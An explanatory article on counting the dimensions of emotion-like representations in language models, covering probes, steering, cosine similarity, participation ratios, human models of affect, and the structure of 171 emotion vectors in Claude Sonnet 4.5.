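# How Many Independent Dimensions Do Affect-Like Representations in Language Models Have?

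## What is measured, and how dimensions are counted

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. While a model runs, its intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in those numbers track emotions and moods. For example, one pattern grows stronger on cheerful text and another on frightened text. An affect-like representation is a pattern of this kind. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

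Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how many separate quantities a description of human mood needs. One influential answer, the circumplex, places affective states roughly on a circle in a plane with two axes: valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). The same question now arises for language models, in a fairly practical form. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built detectors for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models of between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Suppose the wellbeing, interest and focus detectors all read high in the middle of a conversation. Has an observer learned three things about the model, or one thing under three names?

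The number of dimensions depends on what "separate" means and how one counts. Published counts for emotions in language models range from two to about seventeen, and much of that spread comes from differing definitions.

### From text to a probe

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it carries a vector, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and its vectors have 4,096 entries each, so a reply of a hundred tokens produces 3,200 vectors.

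A probe is a direction in this space. Projecting an activation onto the direction gives a score for some concept. The usual way to find the direction is a difference of means, and Martorell and Bianchi's wellbeing probe is a good example of how it goes:

1. Write two system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), one telling the model to be sad and the other telling it to be happy.
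2. Put the same 20 neutral questions to the model under each prompt, for instance "What is photosynthesis, in simple terms?", and record the residual stream at every layer while the model answers.
3. Average the recorded vectors over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. This gives one mean vector for happy and one for sad.
4. Subtract the sad mean from the happy mean, divide each coordinate by its variance within the two groups, and scale the result to length 1. Call it v.
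5. Keep the layer at which v best separates 40 short texts that played no part in the training.

The score of an activation h is then the dot product h · v: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up.

Both sets of answers deal with topics such as photosynthesis, so the subject matter should cancel and leave the mood. The division by variance in step 4 matters because Gemma 3, a model family from Google, concentrates a large share of its activation variance in a single coordinate. Without the division, that coordinate dominates the direction, and the separation between happy and sad collapses or reverses over whole ranges of layers.

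The subtraction leaves everything that differs between the two sets of answers, and mood may be only part of that. The happy prompt tells the model to sound energized, and the prompt for the interest probe tells it to elaborate with energy, so the wording of the instructions alone could make those two probes resemble each other. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure something closer to expressed affect than to a state that exists apart from the conversation.

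A long list of emotion words has no natural opposite to subtract, so researchers subtract a common reference to get each emotion vector. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) ran short stories, each written to depict one of 171 emotions, through six Gemma 2 models. Hollowell averages the residual stream from the 50th token onward, takes the mean for each emotion, and subtracts the mean over all the stories. Hollowell then finds the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to cover half the variance, and removes them from every emotion vector, reasoning that they most likely encode word frequency, length and formatting. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) removes neutral directions in the same way on a much smaller scale, with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral ones.

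Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used neutral text as the reference instead. They recorded the last-token activation for Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with emotions, then subtracted the mean for comments labelled neutral. The resulting vectors all share whatever distinguishes emotional text from neutral text in general. Subtracting the mean over all emotions removes that shared part.

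Unlike probing, steering changes the model's computation. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction v to the residual stream while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, and observes how the output changes. Martorell and Bianchi spread each addition over five neighbouring layers, steering one reply towards happy and another towards sad, then asked a second model which reply sounded happier. Adding any large enough vector can disturb a model, so steering experiments need random directions as a control. In the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, some random directions shifted the model's numeric ratings of its own interest and focus by almost 4 points on a scale from 0 to 9, far more than the interest and focus probe directions did.

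### Three senses of "independent"

Two affect-like representations can be independent in three ways that are easy to confuse. They are geometrically independent if their directions are far from parallel. They are statistically independent, in the loose sense relevant to monitoring, if their scores do not rise and fall together over real text. They are causally independent if steering along either direction does not change how the model expresses the other state.

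None of these implies another, as we can show with an imaginary model whose residual stream has only two entries, x and y. We keep the wellbeing direction at (1, 0) throughout and vary the rest.

| Which independence holds | Interest direction | Activations on the test texts | How the output depends on x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric only | (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | Happy tone and interested tone both equal x + y |
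| Statistical only | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.5), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −0.5) | Happy tone and interested tone both equal x + y |
| Causal only | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | Happy tone equals 0.8x − 0.6y; interested tone equals y |

The two directions in the geometric row are at right angles, but their scores are perfectly correlated. Both scores are 1 on one text and −1 on the other, because every cheerful text in this example is also interesting. Steering doesn't separate them either, since adding 1 to x raises x + y, so both tones rise.

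In the statistical row, the directions overlap, with an angle of about 53 degrees between them. On the four texts, the wellbeing scores are 1, 1, −1, −1, and the interest scores, 0.6x + 0.8y, are 1, −1, 1, −1. Knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, so a monitor gets two separate readings. Steering still changes both tones, for the same reason as before.

In the causal row, the directions overlap and the scores are perfectly correlated. Yet a unit push along wellbeing raises happy tone by 0.8 and doesn't change y, so interested tone stays the same. A unit push along interest adds 0.6 to x and 0.8 to y, but happy tone stays the same because the two effects on it cancel (0.48 − 0.48 = 0).

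In that last case, the push along wellbeing does raise the interest score by 0.6, because the two directions overlap. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that when two directions are nearly parallel, pushing the activation along one also moves it along the other. The later layers determine whether this shift in the activations changes the output, so a causal test has to examine what the model writes rather than rely on a second probe at the same layer.

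In real models, steering directions can be perpendicular or nearly so without being causally independent. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes almost perpendicular steering vectors for five behavioural traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. Steering one trait still shifted others, which the paper interprets as several distinct interventions leading to the same change in behaviour. Causal independence can also hold in only one direction. Sun and colleagues constructed their valence and arousal axes to be exactly perpendicular. Steering along arousal left valence nearly unchanged, but steering along valence, towards either pleasant or unpleasant, increased the text's arousal.

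A single number can summarise how much steering one trait also moves the others. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) steers each of the five standard personality traits in turn, records how far every trait moves, and reports the average movement of the other four per unit of movement in the target. A value of zero would mean that steering moved only the target trait.

Directions can be made geometrically independent by rotating them until they are at right angles, but this can weaken steering. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), strict orthogonality between trait directions made steering substantially less effective, apparently because the overlap carried part of what made each trait recognisable.

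### Cosine similarity and the chance baseline

The standard measure of geometric overlap is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Its square has a handy meaning: cos² is the fraction of one vector's squared length that lies along the other.

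The scale from 0 to 1 is easy to misread, because in a space with thousands of dimensions chance alone produces values very close to 0. If we rotate the coordinates so that a fixed direction points along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector u is the first entry of u. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared entries of u add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/4,096. The typical size of the cosine is the square root of that, 1/64, or about 0.016.

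Two unrelated directions are therefore nearly orthogonal by default. A cosine of 0.02 between a happiness probe and a focus probe is what one would expect between a happiness probe and a random direction. It is fair evidence that the two directions have little to do with one another, but it is not evidence that training pushed them apart. A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times the typical chance value, too large to be explained by chance. But its square is 0.09, so 91 percent of either vector's squared length is still orthogonal to the other. Such a pair can correctly be described as clearly related or as mostly distinct.

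The cosine also connects to the statistical sense of independence, through the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, which records how the entries of the residual stream vary together over some body of text. The correlation between the scores of two probes u and v is

corr = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Real activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, so the correlation generally differs from the cosine. The two would be equal if activations varied equally in all directions, which would make Σ a multiple of the identity matrix. The correlation also depends on the text, because a shift to a different kind of text changes Σ while the probes, and therefore the cosine between them, stay the same. Two probes that are strongly correlated in customer-service chats might be only weakly correlated in fiction.

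### Principal components and the participation ratio

Cosines compare two directions at a time. With 171 emotion vectors there are 14,535 pairs, and researchers want a summary.

Principal component analysis supplies one. Take K vectors and subtract their mean from each. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors spread out most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on down. Formally, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the K vectors, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along the k-th component. The variance share of a component is its part of the total:

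share of component k = λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the first three components of 171 emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B explain 26.7, 13.4 and 11.6 percent of the variance. The first component runs from words like *cheerful* to words like *terrified*, so it is a valence axis. It explains twice as much variance as the second, but the two together explain only 40 percent.

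How many dimensions is that? One could ask how many components it takes to reach 90 or 95 percent of the variance, but the threshold is arbitrary. One could count the non-zero eigenvalues, which is the rank of the matrix, but then a component with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the first. The participation ratio avoids both difficulties:

PR = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio (PR) is exactly D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call PR a soft count because one additional tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by 1 but barely changes PR. PR never exceeds the rank. It equals 1/Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of variance in component k, which makes rough estimates easy. The three shares from Gemma 2 27B alone put PR below 9.7, and since no later component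 can exceed 11.6 percent, PR must be above about 6.3. The same vectors therefore have both a strong valence axis and roughly six to ten dimensions by this measure.

For example, suppose every pair among four unit vectors has the same cosine c. If we leave out mean subtraction for now, we can compute their PR without finding any eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives the identity PR = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. We can use the 4 × 4 matrix of dot products between the vectors in place of Σ because it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the larger matrix built from their coordinates.

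That table has four 1s on the diagonal and twelve entries equal to c everywhere else. Its trace is 4, and 4² = 16. The trace of its square is the sum of all sixteen squared entries, which is 4 × 1² + 12 × c². Hence

PR = 16 / (4 + 12c²)

This equals 16/4 = 4 at c = 0, where the four vectors are perpendicular and span four dimensions, and 16/16 = 1 at c = 1, where all four point in the same direction. For c of 0 or more, the largest eigenvalue of the table is 1 + 3c, so the share of the leading component is (1 + 3c)/4.

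| Cosine c between every pair | Share of the leading component | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 47.5% | 3.15 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 2.29 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 1.37 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |

At c = 0.3, the largest component holds nearly half the total, but the participation ratio is still above 3. Someone who reports only the largest component's share will conclude that one factor dominates, while someone who reports only the participation ratio will conclude that the four states are mostly separate.

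Subtracting the mean removes the one direction the four vectors share, their average. This leaves three equal eigenvalues of size 1 − c, so the participation ratio is 3 whatever the value of c. For four vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.9, the ratio is 1.17 before centring and 3 after it. Both figures are correct, but the centred one reflects only how the vectors differ from each other, while the uncentred one also reflects what they all have in common. An analysis of centred vectors therefore cannot detect a large component shared by all the emotions. This is the same choice of reference that arises when building probes, and it explains some apparent disagreements about models.

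The same formula gives a count of statistical dimensions when correlations between probe scores replace the cosines. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) similarly computes a participation ratio from the correlations among 15 survey answers, where a value near 1 means all the answers move together as one general tendency. For four probes whose scores all correlate at r, this count is 16/(4 + 12r²). Four perpendicular probes can therefore have a geometric count of 4 and a statistical count close to 1, if the text is like that of the geometric-only model above.

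The participation ratio also corrects the chance baseline. The figure of 0.016 assumes that random directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Random vectors that vary the way the model's activations do have a typical cosine of roughly 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio of the activations. This is still 0.016 if the variance is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, but it rises to 0.1 if the participation ratio is 100. A control built from unrelated text is therefore a stricter test than one built from random numbers, especially in models such as Gemma 3 that put much of their variance in a few coordinates.

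Different methods of counting dimensions measure different properties. Points spaced evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, because their covariance matrix has two equal nonzero eigenvalues. The circle's local dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move along it from any point, is 1. The circumplex model places emotions around a circle, so a perfect circumplex would have two dimensions by participation ratio and one by local dimension.

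Counting clusters measures something different. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) grouped 36,308 Reddit comments by their activations in seven models, without using the emotion labels. In every model the cleanest grouping had two clusters, which largely separated positive from negative emotion. But the average activations for the 28 categories (27 emotions and neutral) had an effective rank, another soft count, of roughly 8 to 12, so there was considerable structure beyond the two clusters.

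### Why the count depends on the list of concepts

The number of vectors analyzed limits each of these counts, regardless of the model. K vectors span at most K dimensions, or K − 1 after their mean is subtracted. Four probes can therefore yield at most four dimensions. With the mean subtracted, the 28 categories of Iyer and colleagues can yield at most 27, and 171 emotion vectors at most 170.

Below the ceiling, the choice of words matters as much as the number. Suppose a model represents sadness, anger and curiosity along three perpendicular directions. Uncentred, the participation ratio is 3. Add nine near-synonyms of sadness that all point the same way, and the eigenvalues become 10, 1 and 1, so

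PR = 12² / (10² + 1² + 1²) = 144/102 ≈ 1.4

The count has halved because the list now has a theme, even though the model is unchanged. A list of only unpleasant emotions would likewise shrink the valence axis, since valence would hardly vary across it. English has many words for some moods and few for others, so a list drawn from a thesaurus is uneven too.

Short lists also bias the count downwards in a way that Chun and colleagues work out. If γ is the true participation ratio, and one measures it from P stimuli and Q neurons, then on average

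1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

If the true value is 20 and the residual stream has 4,096 entries, the formula predicts a measured value of about 11.6 with 28 concepts and about 17.8 with 171. Two teams could therefore study the same model with the same method, and one could get a result about 50% higher only because it used a longer list of concepts. The formula assumes that the stimuli are a random sample and that P, Q and γ are all large. Emotion words are not a random sample, so the correction indicates the direction and rough size of the bias but should not be used to convert one published figure into another.

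Some methods raise the count instead. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) obtained a participation ratio of about 17 from 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B, close to the maximum of 19. They defined the distance between two emotions as the accuracy of a classifier that tells them apart, and in that model the average accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer. Because accuracy cannot exceed 1, an average that high means nearly all pairs of emotions are about equally far apart. Equal distances produce the maximum participation ratio, as the centred version of the four-vector example shows. Choi and Weber therefore do not interpret 17 as the number of affective dimensions. They describe the spectrum as diffuse, much like one produced by noise and task-irrelevant variation, and look for individual axes that stand out from that background.

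## Human affect: two axes, four, or dozens of categories

Researchers who study emotion in language models usually compare their results with valence and arousal, two axes that psychologists derived from human judgments. The axes grew out of work on word meaning in general. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and two colleagues published the semantic differential, a method in which people rate words on scales between opposites, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. Ratings of very different words varied mainly along three dimensions: evaluation, potency and activity. In 1977 James Russell and Albert Mehrabian reported ratings of emotion terms on the similar dimensions of pleasure, arousal and dominance. This three-axis model was the direct predecessor of the two-axis circumplex.

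Meanwhile, psychologists who analysed people's reports of their own moods had typically found more factors, between six and twelve, such as sadness, anxiety and anger. They treated each factor as independent of the rest.

### The circle and its data

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, proposed two dimensions, pleasure and arousal. On Russell's circle, pleasure lies at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, displeasure at 180°, depression at 225°, sleepiness at 270° and relaxation at 315°. The model has no separate axis for excitement because it treats excitement as equal parts pleasure and arousal.

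Russell tested the circle on 28 words in four ways:

- 36 students sorted the words into eight categories, then arranged the categories around a circle. Ten of them produced exactly the predicted order.
- 34 other students sorted the words into 4, 7, 10 and 13 groups of similar feelings.
- Raters scored each word for pleasure and for arousal.
- 343 students rated how well each of 518 adjectives, including nearly all of the 28, described how they had felt so far that day.

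Sorting words into groups is a better test than arranging categories around a circle, because it doesn't assume a circle. Russell applied multidimensional scaling to the sorting data, which places words in a space so that similar ones lie close together, and measured the misfit, called stress. Stress was 0.288 with one dimension, 0.073 with two, 0.053 with three and 0.022 with six. Russell chose two dimensions, the point where the stress curve bends.

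In the mood reports, two principal components explained only 45.8 percent of the variance in the 28 adjectives, and the next three added 13.1 percent. When Russell kept all five, one contained *angry* and *annoyed* and another contained *alarmed* and *afraid*. Russell then scored each person on the five components and analysed those scores. Two components explained 70.3 percent of their variance and spanned roughly the same plane as before.

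These percentages put the participation ratio of the 28 adjectives between about 5 and 8.5. The 171 emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B gave a similar range, roughly six to ten. Some of the excess over two is noise, since a person's rating of a single adjective is unreliable. Still, the original circumplex data have two strong axes and a participation ratio well above two.

Russell also found that pleasure and arousal correlated at 0.03 across the 28 words but at 0.36 across people's reports of their moods. Russell argued that the two concepts are distinct but that some combinations occur more often than others. More of the students felt delighted than tranquil, and more felt bored than angry. The cosine of two probes can differ from the correlation of their scores in the same way.

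David Watson and Auke Tellegen's model of 1985 uses the same plane with its axes turned by 45 degrees:

positive affect = (valence + arousal) / √2

negative affect = (arousal − valence) / √2

Positive affect and negative affect are perpendicular axes, despite their names. Positive affect runs from dull to excited, and negative affect from calm to distressed. The choice of axes affects how mixed feelings are explained. According to the textbook chapter *Dimensional Models*, Watson and colleagues treat a mixed emotion as positive and negative affect occurring together, while Russell and colleagues treat it as a blend of states with similar valence and arousal. Both models have two dimensions, because rotating the axes does not change their number.

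### A V instead of a circle

On Russell's circle, a state can be very pleasant and fairly calm, but more recent work often finds few such states. Choi and Weber write that psychologists have increasingly adopted a V-shaped layout, with neutral states at the bottom and two arms rising from there, one pleasant and one unpleasant. In this layout, arousal increases as valence gets stronger in either direction.

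If the relation between valence and arousal were a perfect V, valence would determine arousal, but linear methods would miss this. Suppose five states have valences of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and each state's arousal is the absolute value of its valence. The correlation between valence and arousal is exactly zero, because the two arms of the V cancel, and the participation ratio is about 1.5. Real data only tend towards this pattern, but the example shows that two uncorrelated axes need not measure two separate quantities. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in steering, where pushing a model's text towards either pleasant or unpleasant raised its arousal.

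The sample partly determines whether a circle or a V appears. Russell's list included *serene*, *calm*, *gloomy* and *droopy*, which fill in the lower half of the circle. Choi and Weber attribute the V to the typical distribution of human emotions, in which strongly pleasant or unpleasant feelings tend to be high in arousal.

Choi and Weber's human benchmark is ANEW, a set of norms that Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published in 1999, in which participants rated English words for valence, arousal and dominance. Choi and Weber used only the valence and arousal ratings, so their comparison can show that a model represents both, but it can't rule out other dimensions. IAPS is a comparable collection for images, and Russell and Mehrabian's ratings can serve as a benchmark for emotion terms.

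### Core affect, and the trouble with fear and anger

The standard objection to two dimensions is that they don't separate fear from anger. Both are unpleasant and high in arousal, and *afraid* and *angry* are neighbours on Russell's circle. But a frightened person tends to retreat and an angry one tends to attack, and we could not tell which to expect from valence and arousal alone.

Russell (1980) argued that dominance and similar extra dimensions describe beliefs about what caused an emotion or what will follow from it, and are not part of the feeling itself. He developed the idea in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (2003), where core affect means feeling good or bad, energized or drained. A person can experience core affect as a mood, without linking it to any cause, or can attribute it to something, which starts an emotional episode. Suppose a crash in the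 night leaves someone tense and unhappy. If they blame a burglar, the episode becomes fear, and if they blame a careless neighbour, it becomes anger, though core affect may be the same in both cases.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds a related view, the theory of constructed emotion. Its proponents distinguish at least four ingredients, which *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization* lists as core affect, conceptualization, attention and putting the emotion into words. None of them is specific to emotion. *The role of language in emotion* presents anger and fear as nominal kinds, categories that exist because members of a culture agree that certain episodes belong together, not because the nervous system has a separate built-in mechanism for each. If that is right, the number of emotion categories depends on which concepts people have learned, so there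 is no single number to discover.

The reply is consistent, but it keeps the two axes by narrowing what they describe. Barrett and Russell (1999) wrote in *The Structure of Current Affect* that "the number of dimensions required to describe affect is two", but they were not claiming that two dimensions capture everything that distinguishes fear from anger. An emotion vector for *afraid*, built from stories about frightened people, will probably pick up threats and escapes as well as unpleasant activation. The circumplex, read as a claim about core affect, therefore gives little reason to expect such vectors to lie in a plane.

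### Four dimensions of meaning

In *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, Fontaine and colleagues (2007) assessed how well 144 features applied to emotion words in three languages. Besides subjective feeling, the features covered how a person appraises the event, changes in the body, facial and vocal expression, urges to act, and attempts to regulate the emotion. The words differed along four dimensions, in order of importance: pleasantness, potency or control, arousal, and unpredictability.

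Control ranked above arousal and is the obvious candidate for separating anger from fear, since angry people usually feel more able to act against what bothers them. The fourth dimension is narrower. *Mapping Emotion Terms into Affective Space*, a follow-up with 156 participants, 80 French emotion terms and 68 features, describes it as mostly separating surprise from other emotions, so a list with few surprise-like words might not show it.

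A defender of the circumplex can object that a questionnaire full of causes and actions will naturally produce a dimension for them. Fontaine and Scherer's *From emotion to feeling* partly tests this objection by analysing the feeling features alone. Four factors covered 90.7 percent of the variance: a very strong one for bad versus good, and three much smaller ones for weak versus strong, calm versus restless, and tired. Weak versus strong was closely related to the overall power dimension, so some of that third axis remains when the causes and actions are removed. Russell's reply does not predict this, though valence is far more dominant than a count of four dimensions suggests.

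### Twenty-seven categories, or three factors, from the same videos

The largest well-known count comes from Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*. They showed people 2,185 short videos chosen to evoke a wide range of emotions. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, which reuses the data, reports 853 participants. Some judged whether each of 34 emotion categories applied to a clip, with 9 to 17 people judging each clip. Others rated the clips on 14 nine-point scales, including valence and arousal.

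The videos reliably evoked 27 varieties of emotional experience. The boundaries between them were gradual, with reports shading from anxiety into fear, then horror, then disgust. The category judgments largely accounted for the ratings on the 14 scales, but the scales left much of the category judgments unexplained. This makes it harder to argue that the categories can be recovered from valence, arousal and a few other general scales.

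Han, The COVID-Dynamic Team and Adolphs (2024), in *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos and everyday life*, used about a thousand of the same videos and settled on three dimensions.

| | Cowen and Keltner | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Yes or no to 34 emotion categories | Ratings on 28 varied scales |
| Analysis | Split-half canonical correlation | Cross-validated factor analysis |
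| What earns a dimension its place | Reliable agreement between raters | A worthwhile gain in fit and variance explained, and stability |
| Dimensions found | 27 | 3 |

Split-half canonical correlation divides the judgments of each clip into two halves and finds combinations of categories on which the halves agree. A combination can pass this test while explaining very little variance. Suppose all raters choose "awe" for the same 20 of the 2,185 clips and no others. The variance of that category is about 0.009, compared with 0.09 for a category that everyone chooses for a tenth of the clips. An analysis based on variance explained would give awe very little weight, although the raters agree about it perfectly.

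Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, regard both criteria as defensible. They suggest that three dimensions cover most of the variance in what people experienced, while 27 is the number of distinctions between emotion concepts that people draw reliably. (Two of them, Han and Adolphs, ran the study that found three.)

Barrett and colleagues argued that Cowen and Keltner's method tends to confirm the categories that the experimenters supplied, and recommended the conventional rule of keeping only components with an eigenvalue above 1. Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, replied that their method determines the number of dimensions from the data, and that the conventional rule excludes any category unlike all the others. The second point is mathematically correct. If ratings of awe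 are standardised and don't correlate with ratings of any other emotion, awe forms a component with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the rule discards it however reliable the ratings are.

But the list of categories still limits how many dimensions a study can find. With 34 categories, the count could not exceed 34. Han and colleagues dropped five of their 28 scales as unreliable, and with the remaining 23 they could not have found 27 dimensions under any criterion.

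The number of factors is uncertain even within one study. For reactions to the selected videos, the three factors of Han and colleagues were valence, arousal and one they named generalizability, which explained 41, 24 and 15 percent of the common variance. Six standard criteria for choosing the number of factors yielded 1, 4 or 6. For more than 10,000 everyday experiences that participants reported during the COVID-19 pandemic, the criteria yielded 1, 2, 6 or 8. Han and colleagues kept four factors for these experiences, which together explained only 54 percent of the common variance, compared with 80 percent for the three video factors.

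The number of dimensions found also depends on the task. Rating scales can only reveal differences that the chosen scales cover. Sorting by similarity avoids this limit, but Lin and colleagues point out that it leaves unclear which features each person used to judge similarity. A person who must sort 28 words into four piles will probably rely on broad differences such as pleasant and unpleasant, which favours a low count.

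Lin and colleagues also distinguish emotional experience from emotion concepts. People can use the concept of terror to sort the word *terrified* without feeling any, but they may well feel some while watching a frightening clip. Studies of language models mostly use emotion words and written stories, so they are closer to the human studies of concepts than to those of experience.

### A map of affect in the brain

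Brain recordings might avoid the problems of questionnaires. In rodents, cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, fire as the animal moves through regularly spaced locations that form a hexagonal grid. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, looked for a similar code for emotion in 18 people.

Participants lay in a scanner and watched one facial expression morph into another, or read two phrases in sequence. They then judged whether valence (or, on other trials, arousal) had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Ratings collected after the scan gave each face and phrase a position in the valence–arousal plane, so each trial could be treated as a movement across the plane in some direction. A hexagonal grid looks the same after a 60-degree turn, so if the brain uses one, activity during two movements should be more alike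 when both line up with the grid's axes than when one is 30 degrees off.

Ma and Kragel found this pattern in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. The average similarity was 0.080 for aligned pairs and 0.073 for offset pairs, a small but statistically reliable difference (p = 0.0014). They found no such effect for symmetries of three, four, five, seven or eight directions. A grid orientation estimated from phrases also worked for faces, and one estimated from faces worked for phrases. When Ma and Kragel instead derived the plane from ratings of seven emotion categories, the orientation transferred only from phrases to faces.

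The result is evidence that the brain treats valence and arousal as coordinates of one map. It provides little evidence about whether two coordinates are enough, because Ma and Kragel defined every movement by its angle in a plane and asked participants only about valence and arousal. Distance in the plane predicted activity in the region better than distance along valence or arousal alone, which favours two dimensions over one, but Ma and Kragel did not test whether adding power or control would improve the prediction.

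They unexpectedly found no grid signal in the entorhinal cortex and suggest that weaker scanner signal there may have hidden it. Electrodes avoid that problem, and *Neurons in the human entorhinal cortex map abstract emotion space* reports that electrodes in neurosurgical patients recorded grid-like firing in the medial temporal lobe during an emotional memory task, again across a two-dimensional space.

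## 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They built one vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words, from *afraid* to *worthless*, and measured how the vectors lie relative to one another.

### From 205,200 stories to 171 directions

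Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself wrote the source material for the vectors, producing 12 one-paragraph stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a student accused of plagiarism or a neighbour's tree falling on someone's property. It was instructed not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations. In one angry story, the narrator breaks a coffee mug in the sink while looking at the neighbour's pine tree lying across the roof.

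To compute a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations on its 1,200 stories from the 50th token onward, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and removed the main directions found in neutral dialogues. Hollowell later used the same method for Gemma 2. The last step made the scores vary less from token to token, but the main findings also held without it. Because the stories for every emotion covered the same hundred topics, the effects of topics such as plagiarism and fallen trees should largely cancel out. But the effect of mentioning a racing heart will remain in the fear vector if Claude usually gives racing hearts to frightened characters.

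Subtracting the overall mean also makes the 171 vectors sum to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosine similarity in any model. If all the vectors had the same length, the average cosine between pairs would be exactly −1/170. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, have negative cosine similarity. This means only that the two emotions in such a pair differ from the average emotion in opposite directions.

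The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Two versions of the message differ only in the dose, which is either 1,000 mg (safe) or 8,000 mg (life-threatening). The emotion scores showed no systematic difference in the early layers, but in the later layers the score for *terrified* was clearly higher for the larger dose.

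### Two axes and the other 59 percent

The first principal component of the 171 vectors runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. Sofroniew and colleagues' chart caption lists their shares of the variance as 26 and 15 percent, but the axis labels show 27 and 14, as Hollowell points out in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Either way, the two components together explain 41 percent of the variance.

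To interpret the components, Sofroniew and colleagues compared them with Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings, which cover 45 of the 171 words. The first component correlated with rated pleasure at 0.81, and the second with rated arousal at 0.66. They conclude that the vectors roughly reproduce the circumplex.

The match is good for valence and only moderate for arousal. The second component correlates with the human arousal ratings at 0.66, so it accounts for about 44 percent of their variation. With 45 words, the usual 95 percent interval around that correlation runs from about 0.46 to 0.80. At some layers, arousal is spread across the second and third components. The second component appears to understate Claude's knowledge of arousal. When the researchers had Claude rate the words from 1 to 7, its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.90 for arousal and 0.92 for valence.

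If the variance were spread evenly over the 170 dimensions that 171 centred vectors can span, each dimension would hold about 0.6 percent. The first component holds about 44 times that, so valence is clearly a major axis. But the first two components together leave about 59 percent of the variance among the vectors unexplained. If all the vectors have the same length, then on average 41 percent of a vector's squared length lies in the plane of these two components. A vector with exactly that share makes an angle of about 50 degrees with the plane. The published variance shares imply a participation ratio between about 6 and 11, similar to the ranges for Gemma 2 27B and for Russell's mood adjectives.

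Some of the remaining 59 percent could be noise, but probably not much, since each vector averages 1,200 stories. The clusters give a better idea of what it contains. Sofroniew and colleagues grouped the vectors with k-means, a method that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, and had Claude name the groups:

| Cluster | Number of words | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, excited, optimistic |
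| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, safe, serene |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, thankful, relieved |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, triumphant, greedy, vengeful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, tired, depressed |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | furious, annoyed, stubborn |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | terrified, embarrassed, surprised, awestruck |
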